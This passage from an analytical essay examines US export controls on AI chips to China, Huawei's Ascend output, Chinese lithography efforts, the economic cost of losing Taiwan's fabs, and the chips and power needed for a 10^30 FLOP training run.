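| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM, 24 more types of machine and three software tools, and blacklists 140 companies |
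| April 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
| July 2025 | The US says it will allow the H20 again |
| January 2026 | The US starts to consider sales of the much faster H200 case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | The US requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

Export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came late. Chinese companies could still buy huge amounts of it under the 2022 and 2023 rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

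Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limit. It does 16-bit arithmetic at only 15 percent of the H100's speed, but its memory is slightly faster, so it is good for running finished models. The reversal of July 2025 was part of a trade dispute. Patel and colleagues note that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the sales had to resume before China would restart shipments of rare earths. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

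President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would also allow exports of the H200 to China. US rules score a chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 40,000. A month after the announcement, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set the limit at 21,000 and required memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second. China could receive at most half as many chips of each model as American customers, and every shipment had to pass a test in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing also let Washington collect a 25 percent import tariff.

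H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July 2026, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

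According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips if each sold for $30,000. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping any, but gave no reason. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

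Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them in other countries, which the November 2026 rule covers. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a total score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, 300 B200s or 86 Rubins, which is slightly more than one Rubin rack. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between linked sites.

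The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. So a Chinese company that had to keep its H200s abroad because of Beijing's limits may now also need US permission to use them there.

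### From 22 million possible dies to 1.5 million Ascends

In 2024 Patel said that SMIC could probably process 25,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and that each would yield 50 to 80 good Ascend dies. In the middle of those ranges,

30,000 wafers × 60 dies × 12 months = 21.6 million dies a year

The low ends of both ranges give 15 million and the high ends nearly 34 million.

Patel called SMIC's yield bad, but his figure of 60 good dies per wafer implies a high yield of about 75 percent. The Ascend dies of that time measured about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer held about 80 of them. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield had risen to about 40 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. At 40 percent, a wafer gives 32 good dies, and the annual total falls to 11.5 million.

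Patel said Huawei had shipped 60 million phones with SMIC's 7 nm chips in a year. A wafer holds almost 600 phone processors of about 107 square millimetres each, and about 510 of them would work at the same defect density. Making 60 million working processors would take nearly 10,000 wafers a month, a third of the total. The remaining wafers would be enough for about 7.8 million Ascend dies a year, or 3.9 million 910Cs, which use two dies each.

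Huawei made far fewer. Patel and colleagues estimate that it produced 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000. Those chips contained roughly 1.5 million dies, or 7 percent of 21.6 million. Many of the dies came from TSMC rather than SMIC. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls.

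By then HBM was the limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 3.9 million chips would need 31 million stacks. China had collected about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips over several years. SMIC also had little reason to use more wafers for Ascends, because smaller phone processors yield better and earn more. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, wanted wafers for 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

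In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates output of 1.5 million in 2026:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
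| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Patel and colleagues' forecast for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly right, but they didn't foresee that Huawei would design a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. The 950PR's memory runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C's, so Huawei sells the chip for processing a user's prompt, which depends less on bandwidth than generating the answer does. Patel's firm had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

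Huawei also shrank its dies, and the 950 uses two of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density implied by the 40 percent yield, 58 percent of these dies would work. Each wafer would give 82 good dies, with about 50 percent more total working area than before. Huawei would then need only about 2,200 wafers a month to make all its 950s for 2026. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month by then, so there would be more than enough wafers even if the yield were much worse.

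At two dies per chip, 1.5 million Ascend chips contain 3 million dies, or 14 percent of the total in the 2024 calculation. Other estimates are lower. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million dies.

The chips are also slow. A 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI therefore counts Huawei's 2026 output as equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia.

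### What the controls have achieved

In 2024, Patel compared chipmaking to a jigsaw puzzle. He said the United States took away a piece or two each year, and China learned to make those pieces. He thought the US government should either take away all the pieces at once or leave China alone.

There is good evidence that slow, partial controls helped China prepare. The HBM restrictions of December 2024 gave companies a month to comply, during which Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) explains that BIS normally publishes chip rules in a form that lets it enforce them before public comments close, partly to prevent such stockpiling. The US also exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from many of its rules on chipmaking machines, and their governments adopt similar rules six months later or not at all. ASML can still sell China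 a DUV machine capable of making 7 nm chips. Patel said the controls on SMIC covered particular sites, so SMIC told suppliers that machines for Beijing were for 28 nm chips and used them for much finer ones.

He also complained that the rules let China build better AI chips than it could buy. Huawei's 910B did about 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the H20 did 148 trillion. The comparison leaves out memory, where the H20 was about two and a half times as fast. Still, a Chinese company that needed chips for training had a good reason to choose Huawei.

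The H200 was a partial test of this argument. It is faster than any Ascend, but Beijing held back most of the imports. Patel could answer that earlier controls had already convinced Chinese leaders that they couldn't rely on American chips. But SMIC was receiving very large subsidies before 2018, so China would probably have tried to replace foreign chips anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

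Jon's standard for the controls was much stricter. "Success means they stop," he said in the same conversation. "They're not stopping." He doubted that lithography was decisive, because other technologies would develop to make up for it. The 950PR and N+3 are good examples of such workarounds. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters early. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since both governments had almost shut Nvidia out of the market.

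The controls haven't stopped China, as Jon says, but they could still be worth having if they slow it down, and the estimates favor their defenders on that point. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Together, those chips would be about as fast as 4 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual production is less than a quarter of that. Chinese negotiators also asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, which suggests that the shortage of memory was hurting them most.

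The ban on EUV machines mainly makes each Ascend chip worse, because its transistors take up twice as much room as Nvidia's. SMIC has more than enough wafers for Ascends, but the HBM controls limit how many good chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, which would make the weakness of each chip the larger problem.

Some of the shortage is Beijing's choice. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could add two thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

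### Chinese lithography machines

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production still used ASML's DUV machines in March 2026, according to Patel. He was sure China would have fully domestic DUV by 2030. He also expected it to have working EUV machines by then, though not in large numbers.

China is already developing its own DUV machines. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips but might reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Most, but not all, of its parts were Chinese. Patel and colleagues also describe SiCarrier, a toolmaking affiliate of Huawei that has raised $2.8 billion and copies foreign machines. China seems likely to have a working DUV machine with Chinese lenses, stages and lasers by 2030.

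Making enough of them would be harder. Patel guessed, with little confidence, that China might produce about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but he didn't say which kind. ASML made about 130 immersion machines in 2025, after two decades of practice, so 100 of those would be remarkable. If most of the 100 were simpler models, China would still depend on the ASML machines it already has for its best chips. By Patel's figures, SMIC's Shanghai site has 45 to 50 immersion machines for up to 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At that ratio, another 100 immersion machines would support about 125,000 wafers a month, twice SMIC's expected advanced capacity for 2026.

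China's EUV programme is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype machine early in 2025. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Patel estimates that it takes five to seven years to go from a working laboratory machine to mass production, so the Shenzhen project would reach mass production between 2030 and 2032 even if its prototype already counted as working. China knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before, which ASML couldn't do. But it has to replace Zeiss's mirrors, and stolen drawings don't help much with that. Patel said in 2024 that China had been hacking ASML for more than five years, and that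 it probably had the files but found the machine very hard to build. Epoch AI similarly expects no useful supply of Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

Huawei plans to get around the problem with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. The first Ascend chip to use it should arrive in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser layers in 2028.

### Pooling China's chips

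Patel argued in 2024 that China could match any single American lab in 2025 and 2026 if the government put all of the country's chips in one place, since American chips are split among several competing companies. At the time, no Chinese company had a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. He thought that by pooling its chips, China could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP by 2026 and have one of 10^28 under way.

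A rough count of the chips, in H100 equivalents, uses 0.4 for a 910B and 0.8 for a 910C:

| Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| 507,000 Ascends made in 2024 | 200,000 |
| 805,000 Ascends made in 2025 | 580,000 |
| 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Two million H20s | 300,000 |
| H200s sold in the autumn of 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | about 2 million |

The number of H20s is a guess based on Patel's statement that China was getting more than a million a year. The table leaves out smuggled chips, older Nvidia models and other Chinese designs, which could add a lot.

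OpenAI had about two gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s if it used no newer chips. China's pool was about two thirds as large, so Patel's claim was nearly right for that year. Patel expected OpenAI to have at least five gigawatts by the end of 2026. If the additional three gigawatts are Blackwells, the total is more than 5 million H100 equivalents, and China's pool is about 40 percent of that. His claim therefore looks wrong for the end of 2026, and the gap should widen. In March 2026 he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have ten gigawatts each by the end of 2027 and said China wasn't expanding nearly as fast.

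The training runs would have been possible in theory. If the Ascends from all three years ran at a third of their rated speed, they would finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about three weeks and a 10^28 FLOP run in about seven months. But Chinese companies couldn't use those chips to serve customers in the meantime. The software is also a serious obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for a new model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

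Huawei's newest system, due at the end of 2026, joins 8,192 Ascend chips in one fast network, compared with the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack. Those 8,192 chips do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as six or seven Nvidia Rubin racks. Data moving between distant chips crosses shared links that can get congested, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

Pooling chips also has drawbacks that a chip count doesn't capture. Patel worried that it would crush independent companies such as DeepSeek, whose engineers had achieved a lot with few resources. Jon added that an incompetent official at the top would be a single point of failure, and that one giant cluster would be an obvious target for sabotage. Beijing seems to have distributed chips among companies instead. According to AsiaOne, several internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each.

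### Fast and slow AI progress

Dwarkesh summed up Patel's view in 2026 as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins." Patel agreed, but said that "fast" didn't have to mean human-level AI within a few years. If American data centres earn high returns, the labs can pay for more of them, train better models and earn more. China doesn't have enough chips to do the same. If returns are disappointing, American companies will have overbuilt, while China will have time to complete a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off.

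OpenAI and Anthropic's fast-growing revenue pays for computing power that Huawei can't match this decade. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic HBM would raise that to only about 11 percent. The United States could still narrow its lead by allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which would give China far more computing power than any likely improvement at SMIC.

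The second half is much more speculative, because a slowdown in AI would also reduce what Chinese companies earn from it. China's advantage would be that the state is willing to pay for fabs that lose money. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s a year, compared with about 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. If Nvidia's output stayed at 100 million until 2030 and then grew by 40 percent a year, while Huawei's doubled every year from 15 million, Huawei would catch up around 2035, the year Dwarkesh used as his example of a long timeline. It would take longer if Nvidia's output also grew between 2028 and 2030.

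## What the loss of Taiwan's factories would do

Forecasts of Nvidia's output assume that TSMC's fabs in Taiwan keep running. In 2024 Dwarkesh asked what would happen if an invasion or an earthquake stopped all shipments from the island, and he returned to the subject in 2026.

### How much Taiwan makes

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2024, and 31 percent for less advanced ones. Bits&Chips' *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* counts only foundries, old and new, and puts Taiwan's share at 46 percent, falling to 41 percent by 2027 as subsidised fabs open in China and the United States.

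AI depends on Taiwan more than these averages suggest. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC for their main accelerators, and TSMC will make 3 nm wafers only in Taiwan until its second Arizona fab starts up in 2027. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) puts TSMC's 3 nm target at 165,000 wafers a month. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 36 gigawatts of Rubins a year if every wafer went to them.

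Taiwan had only about 28 percent of the world's packaging capacity in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. But most packaging plants can't do the work that Nvidia needs, and TSMC has its CoWoS lines in Taiwan and is adding more there. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in the city of Taibao into one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases.

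Taiwan very probably makes less than 80 percent of the world's 28 nm chips, the share Patel gave in 2024. This kind of chip is found in display drivers and many simple controllers. Published figures usually combine 28 nm with other older processes, and Taiwan's share of 28 nm alone could be above the 31 percent average for the group. But SMIC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries also make 28 nm chips, and TSMC and its Taiwanese rival UMC make some of theirs in China, Japan and Singapore. Patel was right that Taiwan's share is larger for newer processes, and he may have been thinking of those. In 2023 TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 80 percent of foundry production at 7 nm and below and expected this to fall to 66 percent by 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

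### From falling shares to missing car parts

Patel expected share prices to crash on the first day, because the seven biggest technology companies, which he said made up 60 to 75 percent of the S&P 500, all depended on chips. Their actual share was about half that, which was still large enough to cause a steep fall that day. He expected people to rush to build fabs within weeks and ignore environmental rules. He thought carmakers would have no chips within six months, because the supply would have run out or the military would have taken it.

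Jon, who lives in Taiwan, said people worry about AI, but losing the island's factories would also leave them without fridges and cars. Patel said every car has more than 2,000 chips, and a Tesla door handle has about four. Most are cheap, but a carmaker can't sell a car without them. Similarly, Apple could have the processor for a Mac but not the chip that drives its screen.

A milder chip shortage disrupted car production in 2021, even though Taiwan's fabs were running at full speed. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year. Bloomberg Economics doesn't expect the loss of those fabs to stop car production completely. It says Taiwan supplies about 18 percent of carmakers' chips, and that other countries can replace older types more easily than the 5 nm chips used for self-driving. Phone makers would suffer more. Apple could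 lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales, and phone sales worldwide could fall by as much as 80 percent.

An earthquake would probably do much less damage than a war or blockade. In April 2024, Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years, and TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours. TSMC estimated its loss at about $90 million. A stronger earthquake closer to the factories could stop them for weeks or months, but ships could still bring in replacement parts.

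### What a blockade or war would cost

Bloomberg Economics models a year of each:

| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of phones and other advanced electronics | down 60% | down 75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other products with older chips | down 30% | down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | stops |
| World GDP | down 5.3% | down 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
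| US GDP | down 3.2% | down 6.6% |
| China's GDP | down 8.9% | down 11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | down 12.5% | down 40% (assumed) |

In the model, a factory's output falls by the same percentage as its supply of chips. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of the world's economic output, so cutting their production by 30 to 60 percent would reduce world output by 1.6 to 3.2 percent. Most of the remaining loss in a blockade comes from their suppliers, such as steelmakers that sell to carmakers, and from tariffs and falling markets.

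In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's supply of older types. Buyers in other countries could then not replace Taiwanese chips with Chinese ones. According to the forecast in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, China will have 39 percent of capacity at 28 nm and older by 2027.

The true cost could be much lower or higher. Bloomberg Economics estimates losses over a full year so that its scenarios are comparable, but it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade less than a year. Companies would also limit the losses by saving scarce chips for their most valuable products. But if one missing chip stopped every product that uses chips, a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP. The estimates leave out shortages of Chinese minerals and may understate the effect of a collapse in AI investment.

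In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics had estimated that a war would cost around $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world GDP, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Two years of new fabs outside Taiwan therefore hardly changed the estimated cost. Bloomberg Economics considers both war and a total blockade unlikely for now. It thinks a further rise in tension is the most likely scenario, and that this would cost the world 0.2 percent of GDP in the first year.

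### Ten or twenty gigawatts a year

Patel said in 2026 that the world would add hundreds of gigawatts of AI capacity a year by the end of the decade, but only 10 or 20 if it lost Taiwan and relied on chips from Intel and Samsung. That is a fall of at least 90 percent, although Taiwan has only 62 percent of advanced chipmaking capacity. The larger fall is plausible because Intel and Samsung use their most advanced production lines mostly for PC and phone processors and make few AI chips. At Patel's ratio of wafers to gigawatts for 3 nm, they would need to set aside 46,000 to 92,000 wafers a month to supply 10 to 20 gigawatts a year.

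The first year or two could be even worse. Nvidia would have to redo much of a design made for TSMC's process before Samsung could manufacture it, which could easily take more than a year. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the base dies of its newest HBM. A war could also disrupt shipping to South Korea, where Samsung has most of its fabs.

But Patel left out TSMC's fabs in Arizona. TSMC says the site will make tens of thousands of wafers a month. If it made 50,000 wafers a month at 3 nm or better by 2030 and all of them went to AI, they would add about 11 gigawatts of computing capacity a year.

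Patel also said existing capacity "pales in comparison" to what companies are adding, but he forecasts that they will add about 150 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028. If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the end of 2028, the chips already installed would still work, and each year's additional 10 to 20 gigawatts would increase the total by at most 13 percent. AI companies could keep serving customers, but computing would become much more expensive.

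### Why evacuating the engineers would not be enough

In 2026 Dwarkesh asked whether the United States could reduce the risk by planning to airlift every TSMC process engineer out of Taiwan. Patel replied that this would preserve the knowledge but not the fabs, and that replacing everything TSMC had built would take a long time.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how long a new fab can take, even in peacetime. TSMC had started building it by December 2022 and planned to make 3 nm chips there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). Builders finished the structure in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that machines would start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, and production is due in the third quarter of 2027. An emergency programme could probably shorten that five-year timeline, but it would have to replace many fabs at once.

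It would also need EUV machines. TSMC said in 2024 that it had 56 percent of the world's total. If it still has that share, it has about 150 machines, nearly all in Taiwan. Replacing them would take ASML's entire output for more than a year and a half at the rates ASML plans for 2027 and 2028. Moving the existing ones is hardly practical, since each fills several cargo planes.

Chipmaking machines themselves contain chips from Taiwan, a circular dependency that Patel compared to a snake eating its own tail. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in 2022 that a large industrial company was buying washing machines for the chips inside them. But chipmaking machines mostly use older chips, and ASML needs far fewer of them than carmakers do. Governments could also give toolmakers priority, so this problem would probably delay new fabs rather than prevent them.

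Evacuating TSMC's engineers could still be worthwhile, because the company does most of its research in Taiwan and its foreign fabs would have trouble moving to newer processes without them. But Patel pointed out that if the West took the engineers and destroyed the fabs, China would have a more complete chip industry than the rest of the world.

### Fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany

TSMC had these plants outside Taiwan in production or on the way in December 2026:

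| Site | Products | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm chips | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm chips | Due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | N2 and A16 chips | Due by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December; no production date |
| Arizona, packaging | Advanced packages | Early construction |
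| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Older chips, including image sensors | In production |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm chips | Due in 2028 |
| Dresden, Germany | Chips for cars and industry | Under construction |

The first Arizona fab has yields comparable to Taiwan's, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, and Chen says it already contributes to profits. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If these were all phone processors, at almost 600 to a wafer, they would take about 15,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of TSMC's target for 3 nm in Taiwan.

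For AI chips, the largest gap in American production is packaging. TSMC's Arizona fab has made Blackwell wafers since October 2025, but Nvidia needs CoWoS packaging to turn them into finished accelerators. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported that two packaging plants there should open by 2028. Until then, a blockade could leave Nvidia unable to package most of its American-made dies. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to redesign its packages to use it.

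The older-node fabs in Kumamoto and Dresden should reduce shortages of car parts and other ordinary products. Bloomberg Economics expects the number of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen cars at risk to fall from 1.9 million in 2026 to about 1 million in 2030, as American and European fabs make more advanced chips. Some customers are also spreading their orders. Patel thinks Elon Musk chose Samsung's Texas fab for his robot chips partly because Musk sees a huge risk in Taiwan.

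TSMC's newest processes will still start in Taiwan because a new process has to be close to the research teams, executives said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Arizona will get 3 nm nearly five years after Taiwan did. Most of the plants TSMC plans to build over the next few years will also be in Taiwan, so the island will remain essential to AI through 2030 even if its share falls.

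### Stockpiles and imported gas

Customers' stocks of chips would run out within weeks of a blockade, according to Bloomberg Economics. TSMC had 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but much of it was probably unfinished wafers, which would be stuck in Taiwan.

Carmakers could afford to store more chips. If a car has $1,000 worth of chips and 18 percent of that value comes from Taiwan, a company that makes a million cars a year could stockpile three months' supply of Taiwanese chips, enough for 250,000 cars, for $45 million. Stockpiling 250,000 AI accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $7.5 billion, and no cloud company would leave them in a warehouse while customers were waiting.

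A blockade could also stop the fabs by cutting off their electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy and shut its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Almost half of its electricity comes from natural gas, which arrives by ship in liquid form, and the island usually stores only enough for about 11 days. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. The government could give the fabs priority over homes and other factories, and coal plants have larger stocks of fuel, but the fabs also need imported chemicals and gases.

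The 2026 war with Iran caused a smaller version of this problem, because Taiwan buys a lot of its gas from Qatar. In April, TSMC said the government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more from other regions. The company had safety stocks of helium and other materials, but didn't say how long they would last. It avoided serious disruption, and its revenue rose 12 percent in the second quarter. Other suppliers wouldn't help in a blockade of Taiwan itself, because no tanker could reach the island.

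## The forecast of a 10^30 FLOP training run by 2028 or 2029

AI companies are unlikely to have enough chips to spare for the training run that Patel predicted in 2024, even if Taiwan's fabs keep running normally. "I think 1e30 is very possible in 2028 or 2029," he told Dwarkesh, meaning 10^30 FLOP.

He added almost immediately that the 10^30 FLOP covered more than pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. His total also included post-training, in which the lab improves the model with practice problems and feedback. The rest was some inference and the computing needed to generate synthetic data, which is training material that other models write.

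Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 10^30 FLOP run would therefore take about 50,000 times as much compute. The episode's description gives the multiple as 10,000, and Dwarkesh said 100,000 during the conversation.

Patel extrapolated his figure from the growth of the largest clusters. The largest had 100,000 GPUs in 2024, he expected the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of 2025, and he suggested repeating that tenfold increase each year. At that rate, the largest cluster would pass 240 million H100s during 2028, about as many as a four-month run of 10^30 FLOP needs.

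Real sites have grown much more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the two Colossus data centres now owned by SpaceX together had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025. By November 2026 the largest single site, Colossus 2, had 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) forecasts that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million by January 2028, whereas tenfold growth would have led to 100 million.

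### How many chips it would take

The number of chips depends on their speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of their rated speed that they achieve in practice. For a run of 120 days (10.4 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, on chips that do 10^15 FLOP/s, the calculation is

10^30 ÷ (10^15 × 10,368,000 × 0.4) = 241 million chips

That is roughly the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 1.4 kilowatts each, with servers and network, they would draw about 340 gigawatts.

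A training run on Rubin would need far fewer chips, though how many depends heavily on the number format. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a forecast on the forum LessWrong, puts the power draw of a 72-chip Rubin rack at 225 kilowatts, plus perhaps 10 percent for networking, or about 3.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Chip and number format | Speed, trillion FLOP/s | Chips for 10^30 FLOP in 120 days | Power |
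|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class, 16-bit | 1,000 | 241 million | 340 GW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 60 million | 205 GW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 13.8 million | 47 GW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 6.9 million | 23 GW |

The 8-bit row is the most realistic. Nesov expects labs to pre-train even their largest models in 8-bit, because Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in that format as in 16-bit. A 16-bit run would need slightly more than 200 gigawatts, which is Patel's ceiling for all the AI chips the world could make in 2030.

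Patel's wafer figures imply eight Rubins per wafer, so 13.8 million chips would take 1.7 million wafers. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would need more than ten months to make that many at their 3 nm production target. The cluster would cost about $2.4 trillion to build at $50 billion per gigawatt. Renting it for 120 days would cost $155 billion to $200 billion, at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. Patel's 2024 guess of "multi-hundred billion dollars" is far too low for building the cluster but closer to the cost of renting it.

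A longer run needs fewer chips and so less power; 21 gigawatts would be enough for a nine-month run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year but are unlikely to exceed a year. A lab that starts later can use better chips and training methods, so beyond a certain run length, it does better to delay the start than to train for longer.

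The world will probably have enough chips for the run by then, if one company could use them. The 120-day run needs the equivalent of 122 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, two thirds of them in that year, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power they sell is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the total would reach about 345 million by the end of 2028, and the run would occupy about a third of all the AI computing power ever sold.

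### Spreading one run over several sites

A lab that wanted to complete a 10^30 FLOP training run within months would have to combine many sites. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A 10^30 FLOP run equals about 50,000 of these and would take the site more than 18 years at that rate. Lee assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Shorter number formats would be several times faster, but one site would still be too slow to finish within months.

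In the simplest method, every site keeps a complete copy of the model. The lab divides each batch of training text among the sites, and each site calculates how the weights should change to fit its share. The sites then add up their changes and apply the total to every copy before the next batch begins.

Distance between data centres causes little delay. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking the main American data centres. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange of data needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day training run would have time for about 240 million updates to the model, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

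The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion weights at 8 bits each, the method Epoch AI considered sends each weight's change about twice, or 256 trillion bits. One large network switch handles 51.2 trillion bits a second, so the exchange takes five seconds. If the chips calculated for ten seconds per batch and then waited for the exchange, they would be idle a third of the time. With 32 switches on each link, the exchange would take less than 0.3 seconds and idle time would fall to about 3 percent.

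Dwarkesh asked in 2024 whether the loss would be 20 or 50 percent. Patel didn't know and said the labs kept the answer secret. He was sure that Microsoft and OpenAI had found a way, because Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, and construction permits suggested that it was linking five regions. That sum would pay for only a fifth of a gigawatt of data centre.

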